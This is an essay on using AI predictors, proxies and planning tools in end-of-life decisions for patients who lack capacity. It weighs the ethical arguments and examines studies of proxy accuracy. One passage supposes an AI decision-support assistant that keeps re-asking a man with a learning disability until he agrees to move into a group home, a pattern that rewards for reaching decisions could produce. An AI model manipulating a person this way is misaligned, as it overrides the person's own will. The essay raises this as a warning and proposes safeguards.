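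They also argue that it matters what kind of being decides. In their view, autonomy depends on consciousness, subjectivity and free will, and only another autonomous being can fully respect it. The philosopher Stephen John had already raised a related objection to population predictors, that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons and values behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues discussed his objection in 2024.

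Starke and Jox also point out that nobody would rely on a human proxy who reversed a decision about life support whenever the doctor reworded the question, as language models sometimes do. This is a serious fault, but some models were much more consistent than others in the kidney experiment.

Earp and colleagues reply that knowing what someone wants can be enough. For example, a grandfather may have a firm view on whether he should be treated if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his mental and emotional abilities. Knowing this view helps his family respect his autonomy, even if they never learn why he holds it. Earp and colleagues also doubt that relatives often have the deep understanding Starke and Jox describe, given how frequently relatives are wrong about what patients want.

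The grandfather's example works because his wish covers his exact situation. Suppose he had wanted doctors to withhold treatment if his chance of recovery was below 25%, and they now give him a 40% chance of recovering everything except his speech. He might accept treatment if he had been afraid of burdening his wife, since he could still dress himself and cook, but he might refuse if he had valued conversation above all. To apply his limit to this case, his family needs to know why he chose it.

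Understanding is valuable here because it helps a proxy get new cases right, and researchers can test whether an AI system does so. The Singapore prototype did poorly on this measure because it rarely predicted when people would change their answers. A later system that reliably predicted such changes would offer the same practical benefit as a human proxy's understanding, whether or not it was conscious.

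Starke and Jox could accept this and still insist that the proxy be a person, but then they would have to explain why the proxy's experience of the patient matters. A public guardian might first meet an unrepresented patient in intensive care. If the guardian is still allowed to decide for him, a shared history is not essential. Otherwise, the argument excludes most of the people who decide for unrepresented patients today.

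The remaining argument is that even a stranger can recognise the patient as a fellow human being. That may matter in itself, just as it matters to many people that somebody sits with the dying. It is less clear that a patient would accept a higher risk of the wrong treatment in return, and nobody should assume that she would or would not.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

Doctors can find out later whether a diagnosis made with an AI system's help was right, but they usually cannot find out whether a dead patient would have agreed with the decision to stop treatment. Starke and Jox conclude that responsibility for such a decision means living with it without ever being able to check it, as well as taking the blame for mistakes, and that a statistical model cannot take on that responsibility. They expect relatives and professionals to be tempted to hand the decision to a machine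 for this reason. Starke repeated the warning in an Ars Technica feature, *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* (Belanger, 2025), saying that "AI will not absolve us from making difficult ethical decisions".

The family also needs an explanation. Teva Brender, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, told Belanger that he doubted it would help a family to hear from a black-box algorithm that their grandmother would not want resuscitation. An AI system could partly explain its answer by showing the family the letters and notes it was based on. Depending on the law, a court might be able to make a company or hospital pay for a careless decision by the system.

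When an AI system makes the decision, it is hard to give the family someone to persuade. Suppose a doctor tells a patient's daughter that the system has decided against a feeding tube and that nobody in the hospital can change this. The daughter can ask for the reasons, but finding a flaw in them would not change the decision. If the doctor can change the decision after listening to her, the doctor is deciding and the system is only giving advice. A person is answerable for a decision only if she could have decided otherwise, so a hospital cannot solve the problem by naming a clinician as responsible while requiring her to follow the system.

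The further an AI system's decision goes beyond what the patient said, the more it matters that a human can answer for it. A defender of AI proxies could point out that doctors follow a clear advance directive, which cannot answer questions either. In that case the patient made the decision herself, and the doctor can say so. The same would be true if the librarian had plainly refused a ventilator and her AI system merely passed this on. But she had never heard of the new brain implant, so her brother would learn only that she had told the hospital to do whatever the system decided. If she had appointed a neighbour instead, her brother could ask the neighbour to explain the decision, and could argue against it.

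Human proxies do not always account well for their decisions. A relative can refuse to explain anything, and a committee can spread responsibility until no member feels much of it. These failures are reasons to demand more of the people who decide, and hospitals can do that by asking them to explain their decisions and hear objections.

Starke and Jox think the problem of responsibility remains even when the system only gives advice. They argue that once researchers have shown a predictor to be more accurate than proxies, it is unrealistic to think that proxies will be able or allowed to disregard it, so in practice the system will decide. Emily Moin, an intensive care physician in Pennsylvania, told Belanger that this might happen when a doctor has 24 critically ill patients to see in a day, a relative doesn't want to sit down and talk, and everyone uses the model as a shortcut.

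The few proxies Thiha and colleagues studied disregarded an accurate predictor quite easily, but none of them had an overworked doctor waiting for an answer. A doctor whose only reason for a decision is that the model gave 83% has let the model decide. A hospital could reduce this risk by requiring whoever is responsible to record the reasons for the decision in their own words.

### Deciding as part of caring

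Robert Truog, a bioethicist, and R. Sean Morrison, a palliative care physician, wrote in 2025 that AI should never replace human proxies in decisions about resuscitation, partly because preferences change. They also object to treating resuscitation as a yes-or-no question, because in almost all real cases the answer is "it depends". Truog told Belanger that his own choice might depend on what his children thought, what the treatment would cost and the details of his prognosis. He would want his wife, or someone else who knew him well, to decide.

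This preference rests on an argument about what relatives owe each other. When a wife decides for her unconscious husband, she is looking after him, much as she does when she sits beside his bed or argues with the nurses about his pain relief. She will also have to live with the outcome for years, which gives her a reason to take care and perhaps a claim to be the one who decides. If an AI system decided instead, he might get the same treatment, but she would have done less for him.

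Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, gives a related argument from existentialist philosophy. Thinking about and facing death encourages people to work out which of their preferences matter most, and so to live with integrity. Daus argues that if patients and proxies hand this task to an AI system, they may get more accurate predictions but weaken their own integrity.

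An unconscious patient can no longer do this thinking, so those who would lose out are proxies and healthy people who never discuss their wishes because they expect software to work them out. Moin similarly fears that patients who talk to an AI system will talk less to their families. This may be true, and researchers could test it by comparing families who use such systems with families who don't. For proxies, the benefit of facing death must be weighed against the lasting distress that many of them suffer, and some might have been glad to think about death less.

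Love can also make someone a worse proxy. Sinnott-Armstrong told Kusterbeck that relatives who love a patient may resist letting go, even if they know that the patient would prefer to die, while an inheritance or medical bills can push relatives the other way. Because the wife has to live with the result, her interests may conflict with what her husband wanted. Earp and colleagues add that a son who has always deferred to an authoritarian father may struggle to take charge of his father's care, and they think a prediction could help him accept the role.

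A stronger version of the argument, in which families have the right to decide regardless of what the patient wanted, is implausible. A husband would have no right to refuse his wife a week of antibiotics that would let her recover fully because he found the hospital visits tiring. The family's claim is limited, and much of its force comes from many patients wanting their relatives to decide, as Truog does, though the librarian does not want her brother to decide for her. For a patient with no relatives or friends, the argument gives no reason to prefer a committee of strangers to an AI system.

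The kind of predictor Earp and colleagues want should be able to detect a preference like Truog's, and the right output in his case would be a recommendation to ask his wife. A system that reported only whether he would want resuscitation would miss what he cares about most.

### An AI proxy or only advice

The arguments from understanding, answerability and relationship rule out an AI proxy but allow AI advice. A daughter who reads an AI's prediction can still think about her mother's reasons, explain the decision to her siblings, and make it as an act of care. Truog himself told Belanger that AI might one day give a human proxy interesting and helpful information. The three arguments also count against letting an AI's choice take effect by default unless the daughter objects. If she never reads the message notifying her of the choice, she has not considered her mother's reasons and cannot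 explain the decision.

If the objections about evidence and autonomy succeed, they rule out AI advice as well as AI decisions. A daughter who follows a prediction based on a postcode relies on the same evidence as a system that acts on it directly, and if no prediction can respect autonomy, one that she passes on cannot either. But both objections apply equally to human judgments, such as a doctor's decision based on what local people want or a daughter's guess at what her mother would have said. Someone who accepts those judgments cannot consistently use either objection to withhold AI advice from the family.

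Starke and Jox claim that accurate advice will become binding in practice. If they are right, the other arguments could also apply to advice. But their claim depends on how families and doctors behave, so it could hold in a crowded intensive care unit but not in a nursing home where the daughter has a week to decide.

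## The case for helping people express their own wishes instead

The arguments so far all concern what to do after someone has lost capacity. Other writers propose helping people decide about future treatment while they still can, and helping people with impaired capacity keep making their own decisions. Fewer decisions would then need a human or AI proxy.

Funer and Hempeler respond to the enthusiasm for predicting people's wishes by arguing that developers should put equal effort into digital tools for advance care planning, the process in which people work out and record their wishes for future care.

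Funer and Hempeler regard a directive as a decision as well as direct evidence of what the patient wanted, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A will is similar, because it gives away a woman's house after her death rather than just indicating who she would have liked to have it. If the retired bus driver had signed a refusal of a ventilator, that would have been his decision, whereas his email to his brother is only evidence that he would refuse one.

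Buchanan and Brock had informed choices in mind, however, and many directives don't record informed choices. If a man ticks a box about ventilators without knowing what a ventilator does, it is hard to tell what he has decided.

Funer and Hempeler also cite a practical argument from Heidi Mertes, who suspects that making a personalised predictor accurate could take more work than getting people to write directives. If the bus driver has two hours to answer sample dilemmas for a predictor, he could spend them writing a directive instead. But directives are often vague or don't fit the decision that eventually arises, as with the librarian's brain implant. Funer and Hempeler therefore still see a use for predictors when a patient has left no clear guidance.

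### What the planning tools do

Most research on AI in advance care planning tries to identify people who might benefit from planning, rather than help them say what they want. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning* (Arioz, Allsop and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies, and 39 of them aimed to identify such people, often by predicting who would die soon. Only ten dealt with starting the conversation, and eight with documenting or sharing what the person said.

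In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) built a website intended to help with the conversation. They first sat in on five group consultations at a hospital in Taiwan. A social worker there told them about a patient who said nothing during a consultation and chose to receive every treatment, which is the answer a form would have recorded. The patient's shocked relatives kept asking questions afterwards and learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity, and the patient signed a new document.

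PreCare has three AI assistants built on GPT-4o. One interviews users about their values and follows up on vague answers. Another answers medical questions from material that physicians have checked. The third goes through the consequences of each choice, including side effects, cost and the work it would create for carers.

Twelve people compared PreCare with a version that had no assistants. They wrote about four times as much with the assistants (358 words on average, against 88), and 11 of the 12 preferred that version. They also said they felt better informed and more confident in their decisions, but these are self-reports, and confidence is a doubtful goal here. The assistants made one participant less confident by revealing how little that participant had understood, which may be a desirable effect. Another felt rushed by the chat and thought more deeply when answering the questions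 without it.

One participant would probably have accepted all treatments, but refused them all after learning from PreCare that CPR fails more often than it succeeds. A predictor trained on the Swiss survey answers would reproduce such a mistake, whereas a planning tool can correct it while the person can still reconsider. But if one fact can reverse a whole directive, whoever chooses which facts to show first has a lot of influence over the result.

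Some patients don't have time to sit down and use a website. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) tested a voice system with 55 older patients in a US emergency department. It asked five questions, such as what a good day looks like and what would matter most if time became short. Forty-nine patients finished, and the average conversation took four and a half minutes. Patients rated how well the system had heard and understood them at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.49 for their doctors. The difference could be due to chance, but the study is too small to show that the two are equal.

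In one conversation the system made up a diagnostic statement, although its instructions forbade any diagnosis. When some seriously ill patients began to cry, it told them "I completely understand", a phrase that clinicians learn to avoid. Rahman and colleagues traced the invented diagnosis to a fault in how the software stored the conversation, and saw no technical failures in the 32 conversations after the first 23. But even with a true failure rate of up to about 9%, 32 conversations could pass without a failure. They did not measure whether any doctor used what the patients had said.

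### A draft for the person to correct

A predictor could also help someone write a directive. In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, the intensive care physicians Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya (2025) propose that people consent to a personalised predictor while they have capacity, then check that the living will it helps to produce fits their values. Funer and Hempeler describe a simpler version for resuscitation, which would show a user what percentage of similar people choose CPR when the chance of surviving to leave hospital is above 30%, before the user makes their own choice.

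This arrangement shows the predictor's mistakes to the one person who can correct them. If the bus driver read in a draft that he would refuse a ventilator, he could explain that his email was about months on a machine, and that he would accept a week. Once he had corrected and signed the draft, his doctors would be following his decision rather than a prediction.

The danger is that a person will sign whatever directive the AI drafts. In the Singapore study by Sim and colleagues, some participants accepted the prototype's reasoning after it had contradicted their first choice. They may have learned something or given way to a fluent argument. Developers could test whether drafts sway users by randomly giving some a draft that accepts CPR and others a draft that refuses it. If the signed directives differed between the groups, that would show the draft had influenced what people signed.

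Planning tools can steer people even without AI. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, a Christian organisation, describes a free online tool that offers users who ask for every possible treatment a short video on the harms of overtreatment. It offers users who might want assisted suicide a video on its dangers. Users can see that these videos are meant to persuade them, and can skip them. A chatbot could push users just as hard through its choice of follow-up questions, which they couldn't recognise as persuasion or skip as easily.

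### Whether planning changes care

Even a perfect directive is useful only if it affects later care. R. Sean Morrison, who opposes AI proxies for resuscitation decisions, is also a leading critic of advance care planning. In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021) argued that good evidence now shows it does not improve care at the end of life. They cited a 2018 review of 80 earlier reviews, covering some 1,600 articles, which found no evidence that planning influenced medical decisions, made care more likely to match patients' goals, or improved how patients and families rated that care.

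Rahman and colleagues cite research in which only 37% of seriously ill older adults had discussed their goals with a physician, and other research in which these discussions took place on average 33 days before death.

*The development and feasibility study of Multidisciplinary Timely Undertaken Advance Care Planning* (2022) recounts Morrison's explanation that planning succeeds only if eight steps all go well, which rarely happens in practice. For example, someone has to record the patient's wishes, and the record has to reach the doctors. If the steps were independent and each worked 90% of the time, all eight would work only 43% of the time (0.9^8). Making one step perfect would raise that to 48%. PreCare improves the early steps, but it can't make a hospital find the document or a doctor follow it.

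Defenders of planning have answered in several ways. The same 2022 paper argues that clinicians should take part in the conversation and record its context. This is plausible, but it takes up the clinicians' time that digital tools are supposed to save. *Reimagining and rebranding advance care planning* (2024) accepts that trials have mostly found no effect on care, and proposes that planning aim instead to "Educate, Share and Prepare". A daughter who has heard her mother's views may suffer less when she has to decide, even if her mother's treatment is the same. That would be a real benefit, but a smaller one than planning was originally meant to provide.

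A better reply may be that planning helps some patients more than average results suggest. *Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care* (2023) reports that results vary with patients' priorities, and notes that most US hospitals prolong life unless a document says otherwise. Someone who wants comfort may therefore need a directive, but someone who wants every treatment will usually get it anyway. A trial that combined both groups would understate the benefit to patients who want comfort.

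The review cited in *Reimagining and rebranding advance care planning* found that planning led to care that matched patients' goals only in studies of people who were about to die. This favours conversations held close to the decision, like the one in the emergency department, over a form completed at 50, although such conversations come too late for anyone who arrives unconscious.

Nobody yet knows whether AI tools do better than older kinds of planning. *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* is the protocol for one of the first experimental studies of planning consultations that use a language model. It gives September 2026 as the start of recruitment and September 2028 as the expected publication date for results. The study is a pilot in Hong Kong care homes and works with residents' families, so it may prepare proxies better without any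 resident saying more about their own wishes.

### Article 12 and the right to support

When someone's capacity is already impaired, the case for helping them speak for themselves rests on human rights law. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, gives people with disabilities "legal capacity" on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is a person's standing to hold rights and make decisions that others must recognise, which is distinct from the mental ability that a doctor assesses. States must provide the support people need to exercise their legal capacity, with safeguards that respect their "will and preferences" and prevent undue influence. Most countries have ratified the Convention, but the United States has not.

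The committee of experts that monitors the Convention took a radical view of Article 12 in its first General Comment, in 2014. It held that a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity, even for a single decision, and that states must replace substitute decision-making with support. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee said, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences", not on the person's best interests. On this view, much of the English Mental Capacity Act breaches the Convention.

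Many governments and scholars disagree. Australia and Canada formally declared that they understand the Convention to allow substitute decisions, with safeguards. Supporters of this reading point out that Article 12 does not expressly ban such decisions, and that its requirements of proportionality and regular review would make sense as limits on a guardian. They also argue that no amount of support will enable a patient in a coma to decide, so whoever works out the "best interpretation" of that patient's will is deciding for them.

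The dispute matters more for people who can still express a wish that others think unwise than for people who are unconscious. For an unconscious patient, the committee's test comes close to substituted judgment, and a prediction could be part of the evidence. The committee also counts planning ahead as a form of support, so the librarian's choice of an AI proxy might be easier to defend under Article 12 than a hospital's decision to assign one to a stranger. The committee wants to abolish the kind of proxy that would override a conscious man's refusal because it had calculated his best interests.

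### Help with deciding, and who controls it

Supported decision-making is the usual way to put Article 12 into practice. Kohn (2021) explains in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* that supporters may find information, explain the options, interpret the person's words or behaviour, and tell others what the person decided. Kohn quotes Elyn Saks, a professor with schizophrenia. When her emergency commitment to a psychiatric hospital was ending, Saks wanted to fight any further commitment in court. Her father, a lawyer, urged her to stay voluntarily, because otherwise she would probably have to report the commitment whenever she applied to practise law. She came to think he was right, and she still consults her husband and friends about major decisions.

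An AI system could do some of this work well. It can explain the same operation ten times without impatience, and Funer and Hempeler note that language models can simplify medical language within seconds. The woman with the stroke could not follow a conversation about a feeding tube. Before anyone predicts her choice, someone should find out whether she can follow pictures and one short sentence at a time, because if she can, she may have capacity.

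The evidence for support is thin, even when humans provide it. The advocates' page *What is Supported Decision-Making?* describes an evaluation of one US pilot that found support an effective alternative to guardianship, but only nine people took part. In dementia, support may only delay the need for a proxy, according to *Supported Decision-making as an Alternative to Guardianship* (Trends in State Courts, 2023). The delay also lets supporters learn the person's values, which would make them better guardians later.

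Kohn worries most that a supporter can control the person while appearing to help. Suppose a supporter dislikes one of the person's friends. She keeps raising the subject until, after a quarrel, the person says he never wants to see the friend again. She then drops the subject and blocks the friend's number. In Alaska, Delaware and Nevada, the law lets supporters enforce a decision without the person's involvement, so he may never get a natural chance to change his mind. Unlike a guardian, a supporter does not answer to a court, and several states protect third parties who rely in good faith on what the supporter tells them.

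An AI supporter could do the same thing more efficiently. Suppose a man with a learning disability uses an AI assistant to help him decide whether to move into a group home, and he would say no on four evenings out of five. If the assistant asks on up to ten evenings and stops at the first yes, it has about an 89% chance of getting one (1 − 0.8^10), assuming that each evening's answer is independent. Each conversation might look patient and fair. A developer who rewarded the assistant for reaching a decision could produce this pattern by accident.

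To remedy this, the assistant should treat yes and no alike. The developer could fix in advance how often the assistant will ask, and have it return to the question as readily after a yes as after a no. It should report all of his answers, so that his social worker learns that he agreed twice in ten evenings. He should also be able to cancel a decision by saying so. Kohn points out that people who really need support are often in no position to recognise or report abuse, so it would be wrong to rely on the man himself to notice the pattern.

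### A contented person whose directive refuses treatment

Helping people express their wishes does not settle what to do when an earlier wish conflicts with a current one. Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student had described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed her sandwiches, painted much the same picture every day, and read mysteries without following the plot. Dworkin asked what her doctors should do if, years before, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that a week of antibiotics would probably cure.

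Dworkin gave earlier wishes priority in such cases, so he would withhold the antibiotics. He distinguished a person's interest in pleasant experiences from her interest in living the kind of life she believes in. Margo can still enjoy her sandwiches, but only her earlier judgment was about her life as a whole. If a woman thought it degrading to end her life in dementia, her cheerfulness once she has it does not show that she was wrong.

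The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser would treat Margo. Dresser argued that people often sign directives knowing little about dementia, and that Margo can't use what she has since experienced to reconsider hers. Many people also care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin supposed. If dementia has changed Margo profoundly, it is even unclear how much authority her earlier self should have over her care now.

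Preference predictors are built on Dworkin's view, often without argument. Earp and colleagues say the population predictor aims at the values that patients held "when last autonomous". A personalised predictor trained on Margo's old letters would do the same. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes predicting a patient's preferences about future health conditions from predicting the preferences of the future person, and notes that human proxies face the same limit. More data about Margo's past would only increase the system's confidence in its predictions of what she used to want.

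A planning tool could raise this conflict while the person can still think about it. It could describe a woman with dementia who is happy, recognises nobody and has pneumonia, and ask whether the refusal of treatment should still apply. An answer would address Dresser's complaint that people write directives without knowing enough, but not her doubt that an earlier self has authority over a later one. If Margo had considered that case and still refused, the argument for withholding antibiotics would be strong. If her directive only mentioned "dementia", her doctors should treat the pneumonia, because they can't tell whether she had imagined being content.

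Some would treat her in either case, because they could reconsider treatment at the next infection but could not reverse her death. But the same reasoning would apply at every infection, so her directive would never take effect. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should tell people, before they sign a directive like hers, that it would never be followed.

### People who never had capacity

American courts have tried to apply substituted judgment even to people who have had a profound intellectual disability since birth and left no earlier choices to go by. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts approved withholding chemotherapy from Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia who had never been able to speak. It asked what he would have chosen if he were competent, but took into account his incapacity, which meant he would not have understood why people were causing him pain. In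 1981 New York's highest court called this kind of question unrealistic for John Storar, who had a similar disability and bladder cancer, and held that his mother could not stop his blood transfusions.

The New York court was right about the question. A competent Saikewicz would have been a different man with different preferences, and no data could reveal them. A population predictor would only show what people with capacity say they would want, and a personalised one would have none of his writing to learn from.

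The best interests standard, which applies instead, allows decision-makers to consider the person's own responses. Kohn observes that even people with profound disabilities can usually make some choices, such as what to eat and whom to spend time with. An AI system could look for patterns in years of care notes, and might find that a man stops eating after every hospital stay, or stays calm during injections if a particular nurse is there. Such patterns are good evidence of how much a treatment would distress him. But he has never been able to compare six bad weeks with two more years of life, so the patterns can't show whether he would accept one for the other, and someone else has to make that comparison.

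A system that claimed to go further and put his wishes into words would need a strict test. In the 1980s and 1990s, many families believed that people who could not speak were typing messages while a helper steadied their hand. Researchers then showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures. The typed answers named what the helper had seen, though most of the helpers had sincerely believed they were not choosing the words. Researchers could test an AI interpreter in a similar way by offering the man one drink and telling the system it was another. The words are not his if the system's account of what he wants follows what it was told rather than what he did.

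## What accuracy figures show and what they cannot show

The picture test exposed the typing helpers because the researchers knew which picture the disabled person had seen. Researchers testing a proxy or a preference predictor have no answer that certain to check against, so they ask people who still have capacity what they would want in an imagined illness and count how often the proxy or predictor gives the same answer. Supporters and critics of AI proxies both quote the resulting percentages, but these are weaker evidence than they seem.

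### How often human proxies are right

The finding that proxies are right about two thirds of the time (68% overall) comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006), which combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. Patients said whether they would want a treatment such as a ventilator or CPR, and their proxies separately predicted the patients' answers. In one scenario, reproduced in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, a major stroke leaves the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. Proxies were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

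A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), found accuracy rates from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Both extremes come from a single experiment with 14 pairs. Every proxy who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. The experiment is tiny, but it suggests that some proxies predict incorrectly because they cannot picture the illness, even if they know the patient well.

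The review also weakens the case that discussion doesn't help proxies predict what patients want. In one study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were almost twice as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life care with the proxy in detail. But in a survey of 2,750 pairs, discussion made proxies less likely to say they were unsure without making them less likely to be wrong.

A proxy can also know what the patient wanted and choose something else. In *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) asked 1,445 American adults, drawn from the public rather than from people acting as proxies, what a husband or wife should choose for an unconscious spouse of 85. When the patient had asked in writing for life-extending treatment while still healthy, 27.5% of respondents chose comfort care instead if the patient had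 dementia, compared with 7.8% if the patient had a physical disability but no dementia. When the patient had asked for comfort care, 9.2% overrode the request if the patient had dementia, compared with 23.1% if the patient did not.

A predictor would not have helped these imaginary patients, because the respondents already had their wishes in writing. Some respondents may have overridden those wishes on purpose. When Nicholas and colleagues coded a sample of comments, 39% mentioned the patient's quality of life, the same share that mentioned honouring the patient's wishes. A respondent who agreed with Dresser about Margo would not regard overriding the written wishes as a mistake.

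Prediction could be more useful when the patient left no clear wishes and the proxy relies on their own preferences. In the experiment summarized in *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (US National Bureau of Economic Research, 2024), 51% of respondents who would want their own lives extended despite disability chose the same for a patient with dementia whose wishes were unknown, compared with 11% of those who preferred comfort care for themselves.

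### Comparing a predictor with the commonest answer

In a hypothetical hospital, 70 of every 100 patients who lose capacity would want CPR. A rule that always predicts yes is right 70% of the time but never identifies anyone who would refuse. A predictor that is right for 70% of the patients who want CPR and 70% of those who don't is also right 70% of the time. It correctly predicts yes for 49 of the 70 who want CPR and no for 21 of the 30 who don't. But it also predicts no for the other 21 patients who want CPR, so half of its "no" predictions are wrong.

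The rule and the predictor are equally accurate, with 30 errors each. All of the rule's errors are unwanted attempts at CPR, while 21 of the predictor's would deny CPR to someone who wanted it. If denying wanted CPR is three times as bad as attempting unwanted CPR, the predictor's errors count as 72 and the rule's as 30, a difference that the accuracy figures don't show.

Real proxies often fail to do better than a rule that always gives the patients' most common answer. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 emergency patients in Michigan, and the people accompanying them, about an imagined stroke. Each decision was between the standard clot-dissolving drug and one alternative. The published counts are enough to calculate how accurate the rule would have been.

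| Alternative to the drug | Always giving the commonest answer | Proxies | Patients with the less common answer whom proxies predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 97.5% | 96% | 1 of 5 |
| A procedure to remove the clot | 90.5% | 87% | 2 of 19 |
| A trial with a fixed 50:50 chance of each treatment | 78.5% | 74% | 9 of 43 |
| A trial that moves patients towards the treatment doing better | 58% | 49% | 41 of 84 |

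Proxies in the study by Bryant and colleagues scored below the rule on every decision, although the researchers conclude that proxies accurately predict preferences for standard stroke treatments. Almost everyone wanted the drug rather than no treatment, so a proxy could score 96% without knowing anything about the patient. Personal knowledge matters most for patients who disagree with the majority, and proxies recognised only two of the 19 who wanted the clot removed. The proxies still rated their certainty between 7.5 and 8.4 out of 10 on average.

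Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the clot-removal decision, chance alone would produce 86% agreement and the observed figure was 87%, which gives a kappa of 0.07. Bryant and colleagues object that kappa is misleadingly low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Their objection is reasonable, because only five patients refused, too few to measure how well proxies recognise refusals. But the study's limited ability to detect skill is not evidence that the proxies had it.

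The rule also benefits from hindsight, because it uses the most common answer among the same 200 patients. An older study, *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, makes the same comparison with many more decisions. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over about four treatments in nine imagined illnesses. The proxies these patients had chosen predicted their answers no better than a model that used the most common answers.

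On one question in *I Wish I Knew*, a study of Swiss couples, partners did worse than a rule that always predicts the majority's choice. If they became incapacitated and doctors thought they were unlikely to recover capacity, 94.6% of participants would want to forgo life-prolonging measures, so the rule would be right 94.6% of the time. Their partners were right 81.3% of the time. Some partners said they had no idea, but even those who gave an answer were right only about 91% of the time.

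AI predictors should also be compared with always guessing the most common answer. The Swiss resuscitation models were probably 5 to 12 percentage points more accurate than that baseline, a modest gain but larger than many human proxies achieve. Ahmad told Belanger that he wants AI surrogates to be right about "two-thirds" of the time, which would match human proxies. But if two thirds of his hospital's patients want CPR, predicting yes for everyone would reach that target without any AI.

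### What counts as the true answer

All these scores use hypothetical choices as the correct answers. Earp and colleagues concede that no method of prediction can be fully validated for a real patient. Nobody can ask her while she lacks capacity, or at all if treatment stops and she dies. If she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. They point out that human proxies face the same problem, which is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty only from AI. But the problem also limits how confidently anyone can claim that AI does better than human proxies.

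At Harborview, Ahmad plans to ask patients who survive whether the model predicted their wishes correctly. Emily Moin, the intensive care physician, told Belanger that some patients' preferences change after life-saving treatment because they now know what to expect. A survivor who is glad to be alive may also misremember how she felt beforehand. Survivors are the people for whom treatment worked, so they probably approve of it more often than the patients who died would have. A model could therefore do well in such a test by predicting that nearly every patient would want treatment.

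Treating hospital orders as the correct answers would be worse. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which orders in the medical record matched patients' stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. A model trained to reproduce those orders would mostly learn hospital practice rather than patients' wishes.

Even a sincere answer may be about the wrong situation. In the Swiss survey discussed in *I Wish I Knew*, most respondents wanted CPR if they had a cardiac arrest in their current health, and nearly all wanted to forgo life-prolonging measures if they had an illness from which they would probably not regain capacity. The paper treats these answers as inconsistent, but someone can sensibly want CPR today and refuse it after a devastating stroke. A model trained on the CPR answers learns what people want in their current health, but few patients who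 need a proxy are still that healthy.

Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) argue in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that predictors have failed to reach hospitals because of this kind of simplification. In their view, designers have copied advance directives, so the predictors cover a few general preferences without accounting for the setting, the timing or the people involved. After a severe brain injury, for example, a family may need to decide whether to continue life support for another three days while the prognosis becomes clearer, and a prediction about life support in general doesn't answer that question.

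Preferences also change with time. R. Sean Morrison told Belanger that choices about hypothetical scenarios "do not correlate" with those people make in real time, and that better prediction cannot fix this. Taken literally, this would make advance directives and a daughter's memories useless too, but he is right that changing preferences limit what any predictor can achieve. Suppose 30% of patients, about the share in the review cited by *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, reverse a yes-or-no choice between an interview and their illness, and nothing in the interview indicates who will do so. A system that predicted every interview answer correctly would match 70% of the choices patients make when ill. One that predicted 90% of the answers correctly would match 66% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Raising the system's accuracy from 90% to 100% would therefore add only four points, while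 asking patients again shortly before surgery could add much more.

Morrison and Robert Truog suggest a more modest use for such research: finding out which kinds of patients have stable preferences. Doctors could then give old evidence more weight for those patients.

Moin's most serious objection concerns unrepresented patients. She expects hospitals to want predictors most for these patients, but "you'll never be able to know" the true answer for them, so nobody could measure the model's errors or find out whether it was biased against them.

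### Who bears the errors

A predictor can have good overall accuracy and still fail for a particular group. If it is right for 78% of 900 patients but only half of another 100, its overall accuracy is about 75%. Ahmad warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, so a predictor that learns from records would have the least information about them. The experienced proxies Howard and colleagues interviewed also raised the concern that predictors might be biased against minority groups.

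Equalised odds, one proposed standard of fairness, requires a predictor to make each kind of error at the same rate in every group. The predictor in the invented hospital would meet this standard if, in every group, it were right for 70% of those who want CPR and 70% of those who don't. Suppose that 90% of patients in one community want CPR. Of every 100 patients in that community, the predictor would correctly predict refusal for seven and wrongly predict it for 27. About 79% of its predictions of refusal would then be wrong, compared with 50% in the rest of the hospital. A doctor who trusted these predictions equally for every patient would wrongly withhold CPR more often in that community, even though the predictor meets the standard.

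Ahmad argues that fairness also depends on whose moral outlook a system adopts. Two patients with the same illness may reason differently, one from personal autonomy and the other from duty to family or faith. In Confucian ethics, families typically make end-of-life decisions together, so Ahmad suggests that a system might help relatives negotiate instead of predicting a single preference. Islamic ethics treats life as a trust from God and recommends consultation among the family and physicians that includes the patient's preference.

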